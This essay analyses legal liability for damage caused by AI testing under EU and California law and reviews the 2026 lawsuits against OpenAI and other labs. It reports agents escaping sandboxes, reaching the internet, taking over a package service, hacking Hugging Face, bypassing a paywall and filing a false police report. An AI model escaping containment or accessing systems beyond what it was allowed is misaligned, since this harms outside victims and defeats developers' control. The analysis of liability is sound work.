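Article 60(9) of the EU's AI Act holds a developer liable under the applicable EU and national law for damage caused during its testing in real-world conditions. The clause mainly prevents a developer from arguing that an approved test plan excuses it. It does not create a new claim or make liability strict, so the injured person still has to find a suitable rule in national law. Some countries have rules that favor the injured person. In Germany, for instance, the registered keeper of a car is generally liable for injuries it causes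 on the road even without fault, so someone hit by a test car there may not need to prove negligence.

The other main route is the new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853). It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, while the 1985 directive still governs earlier ones. The claimant has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link, but not carelessness. Software counts as a product, and a company that develops a product for its own use counts as a manufacturer.

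A company escapes liability if it proves that it neither placed the product on the market nor put it into service. Placing a product on the market means first supplying it for distribution, consumption or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether paid or free. Putting it into service means its first use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has already placed it on the market. The start-up's liability would therefore depend on how it ran the trial.

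| What happens | Would the directive probably apply? |
|---|---|
| The robot runs over a visitor's foot in the company's yard | No, because it is still in development |
| The company's staff run it along a street with sandbags aboard, to collect data | Arguable, because this is commercial work but the product is unfinished |
| The company's staff run it along the same street, delivering a supermarket's groceries | Yes, as a product put into service |
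| The company lends it to a hospital, which uses it to carry laundry | Yes, as a product placed on the market |

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted the older version of this defence narrowly in 2001. A Danish hospital had made a donor kidney unusable by flushing it with a defective fluid from the pharmacy of another hospital under the same authority. The fluid had never been for sale, but the court held that using it to treat a patient was enough to defeat the defence. The court also indicated that the defence covers uses the producer did not intend, for example before manufacture is complete. A developer whose agent escaped from a sandbox would rely heavily on that remark.

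Another defence covers defects that nobody could have discovered. The company must prove that the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge made discovery impossible when it supplied the product or while the product was still under its control, so its own ignorance isn't enough. Under the old directive, an English judge decided in 2001 that this defence did not protect suppliers of blood infected with hepatitis C, because the suppliers knew that some bags would carry the virus, even though they could not tell which. If courts read the new directive in the same way, a developer that knows its agents sometimes break out cannot use the defence because it couldn't tell in which run one would. Member states may also remove this defence, within limits.

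The directive also makes proof easier for the claimant. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses or if the product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect that the claimant has shown to be likely.

Mr Osei could claim under these rules for his broken wrist, and for his bicycle unless he used it only for work. Hugging Face couldn't, because only natural persons can claim. The directive also covers destroyed or corrupted data that its owner did not use professionally, but it does not list leaked data. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to help people prove fault in AI cases but withdrew it in 2025, so businesses harmed by a test have to rely on national law.

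### California's ban on blaming the AI

Since January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously. The rule, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code (AB 316), applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. It is not limited to products on sale, so it covers prototypes too.

The ban only stops a defendant from arguing that it is not responsible because the agent decided to act as it did. The defendant can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, or the fault of other people. For example, it can argue that no reasonable developer would have expected an agent to do this, and may use much of the same evidence that would have supported the banned argument. Courts will have to decide where the permitted argument ends and the banned one begins.

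The section also doesn't create a new right to sue, and it doesn't make liability strict. The plaintiff still has to prove whatever her claim requires. If it requires knowledge, the agent's reasoning about what it was doing does not automatically count as the company's knowledge.

### The lawsuits of 2026

In the second half of 2026, plaintiffs asked courts in California and Florida to change how companies develop and test AI models.

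| Plaintiff | Defendants | Legal basis | Main remedy sought | Latest reported step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) | OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law, based on California's hacking statute | Injunction; no damages | Complaint dated 29 September |
| Four nonprofits | Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceX | Unfair Competition Law | Injunction | Complaint in November |
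| California's attorney general | OpenAI | Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance | Injunction, surrender of profits, civil penalties | Complaint filed 16 November |
| Florida's attorney general | OpenAI and Sam Altman | Consumer protection, negligence, strict liability, public nuisance and others | Temporary injunction | Motion filed 28 September in a suit begun in June |

California's Unfair Competition Law lets people sue over unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. A practice can be unlawful because it breaks some other law. This is useful to LASST because only the owner or lessee of a hacked computer can sue under the hacking statute itself, and Hugging Face has not sued.

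According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI knowingly accessed Hugging Face's computers without permission or caused that access, took or used data, and introduced a "computer contaminant". LASST relies on section 1714.46 to preempt the defence that the agents were responsible, arguing that OpenAI both developed and deployed them. Business Today's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over Hugging Face system breach incident* reports that LASST also accuses OpenAI of supervising the agents poorly after switching off their safeguards.

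"Knowingly" may be the hardest part to prove. OpenAI knew it was running agents that could hack, but says it did not know they were inside Hugging Face until after the attack. LASST could argue that continuing after the earlier escapes was close enough to knowledge, but a judge might call it recklessness instead.

LASST also has to show that it lost money or property itself. It says its staff took dozens of hours from other projects to explain the incident to regulators, civil society and the public. In 2023, California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association whose staff had spent time resisting an insurer's policy. The court required that the time serve the organisation's existing mission and be separate from work on the lawsuit. OpenAI may reply that briefing regulators about AI incidents is LASST's ordinary work.

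LASST wants an order forbidding OpenAI from knowingly entering other people's computers without authorisation, directly or through its agents. The order would mostly repeat existing law, although a company that breaks a court order can face quicker punishment. It would also do little to stop an attack the company doesn't know about. ABC News' *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST also wants changes to OpenAI's development practices, which would probably help more. OpenAI says it has taken a series of actions since the attack but calls the suit "completely without merit".

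California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, does not need to show an injury of his own. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how strictly it controlled its tests, removed safeguards from models it knew were dangerous, and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. He says the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give his office details about these incidents. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that OpenAI reported the incidents itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

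A public nuisance in California interferes with a whole community or a considerable number of people. Bonta argues that unsafe testing threatens anyone whose computer is online, and that the possible harm outweighs the social value of such testing. OpenAI could reply that the agents harmed only a handful of organisations and the danger to everybody else is speculative.

He also asks for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each loss of control as one violation, 80 of them would cost OpenAI's two legal entities $400,000 in total, which is trivial for a company of that size. If it counted each customer who had read a misleading promise about safety, the total could reach billions of dollars. The injunction and the claim for profits may matter more either way.

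OpenAI replied that the suit appears to single it out over a challenge "identified by every major AI lab" (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). It pointed to its published technical and independent reports and its strengthened safeguards, and said it would continue to work with Bonta's office. No court had ruled on any of the allegations when the International Business Times reported on the case.

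The four nonprofits did sue other labs. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), the nonprofits, whose lawyers include LASST's founder, name five developers and allege a pattern of attacks and other losses of control. Their examples include an attempt to hack a university's digital library, a false report to the Philadelphia police, and an agent that bypassed a paywall to reach Georgia's vote-count data. Like LASST, they must show that they lost something themselves.

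Florida's case originally concerned the public's use of ChatGPT, not testing. ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* describes ten counts, and the Florida Attorney General also wants to hold Altman personally liable. In September the state asked for a temporary injunction to block OpenAI from developing models without independent oversight. A court normally grants one only if the plaintiff is likely to win and would otherwise suffer harm that money can't repair. Florida may find it hard to connect its original claims to the injunction request, since evidence that a released chatbot hurt teenagers does little to show whether an unreleased agent will escape from a test.

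### What California must show about foreseeability

Bonta calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". Parts of his case could succeed even if he is wrong about this, because OpenAI may have misled people about its testing whether or not it could have predicted the attack. But foreseeability matters to the claim that the tests were unreasonably dangerous, and section 1714.46 still allows OpenAI to argue that the attack was not foreseeable.

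California should have to show that OpenAI could have predicted that agents in this test would escape and break into somebody else's computers. It doesn't have to show that OpenAI could have named the victim or the flaw the agents would use, but a general awareness that AI can be dangerous shouldn't be enough. The state would need evidence of what OpenAI knew before the attack.

| Evidence | What California can argue | What OpenAI can reply |
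|---|---|---|
| OpenAI had allegedly warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade | It understood the danger | The warnings were general and did not concern this test |
| It gave agents hacking tasks with their safeguards off | It knew they could attack computers and would not refuse | Measuring this was the purpose of the test, and it relied on isolation |
| Agents reached the internet in May | It knew, or should have known, that the isolation could fail | Getting online is not the same as attacking a stranger |
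| On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over the package service | The agents were attacking computers that were not their targets | The service belonged to OpenAI, which fixed the flaws it knew of |

The last row is the most useful to California because OpenAI restarted the tests two days later. By then, an attack on an outsider was only a small escalation from what had already happened.

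OpenAI can argue that no single person had all the information. This is a weak defense against a charge of carelessness, because the law generally treats a company as knowing what its staff learn while doing their jobs, and a careful company would have passed the warning on. The argument may work better against LASST, which has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly.

OpenAI can also argue that the attack was unprecedented. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* quotes Hugging Face's chief executive saying in August that it felt "very weird and unprecedented to us". But harm can be foreseeable before it has happened, and the 2024 paper about an escaping worm had described much the same danger.

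OpenAI later described the attack as a "warning shot", according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). That description proves little either way, because it shows what the company thought afterwards. The state needs the messages that staff sent in May, June and early July, which are among the records it and OpenAI are fighting over.

### Insurance and developers that cannot pay

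Someone who wins a case against a developer gains little if the developer has no money, and a developer that can't pay for all the damage it might cause has less reason to be careful. Suppose a start-up with $2 million plans a trial that has a 1% chance of causing $50 million of damage. The expected damage is $500,000, but the start-up can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $20,000. A precaution costing $100,000 that removed the risk entirely would make the public much better off, but the start-up would save money by leaving it out.

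Weil suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance. An insurer that covered the full $50 million would charge at least $500,000 for this trial without the precaution and very little with it, so the start-up would take the precaution. This works only if the insurer can check that the start-up has taken it, so the start-up would have to show the insurer the safety case and the test logs.

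California already requires companies that test driverless vehicles to show that they can pay $5 million in damages, through insurance, a bond or their own funds. That would cover most single injuries but not a fleet-wide failure. Weil wants the requirement for AI developers to begin when a company starts using a model internally, or even earlier, because the attack on Hugging Face came from a test, which a requirement that began at public release would not have covered.

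A developer's ordinary policy may not cover a trial. Since January 2026, American insurers have had standard wording that lets them exclude generative AI from general liability cover. The developer should ask for written confirmation that the policy covers prototypes, injuries to bystanders, and damage to outside computers. It should also describe the test truthfully, since an insurer may refuse to pay if the developer said it was testing a chatbot but was running hacking agents.

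Some risks are uninsurable because they are too big for any insurer or would produce thousands of claims at once. Weil proposes that courts award punitive damages in proportion to the uninsurable risk the developer's conduct imposed. If a careless test did $1 million of damage but also carried a one in 10,000 chance of a $100 billion disaster, a court could add $10 million to the award.

This would be difficult under present law. California allows punitive damages only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, and ordinary carelessness isn't enough. The US Supreme Court has said that a punitive award more than nine times the actual damages will rarely be constitutional, so the $10 million in this example would probably be slightly too high. Courts may take some account of harm that was likely but did not happen, but a one in 10,000 chance would be hard to describe as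 likely. A large award would also have no effect on a start-up that is already bankrupt.

The nuclear industry has dealt with a similar problem by sharing the cost of accidents. American reactor operators must buy private insurance, and if an accident exhausts it, every operator has to contribute to a common fund, up to a limit. Frontier AI developers could set up a similar fund for their tests. Each developer would then have a financial reason to care whether its competitors' sandboxes were really offline.
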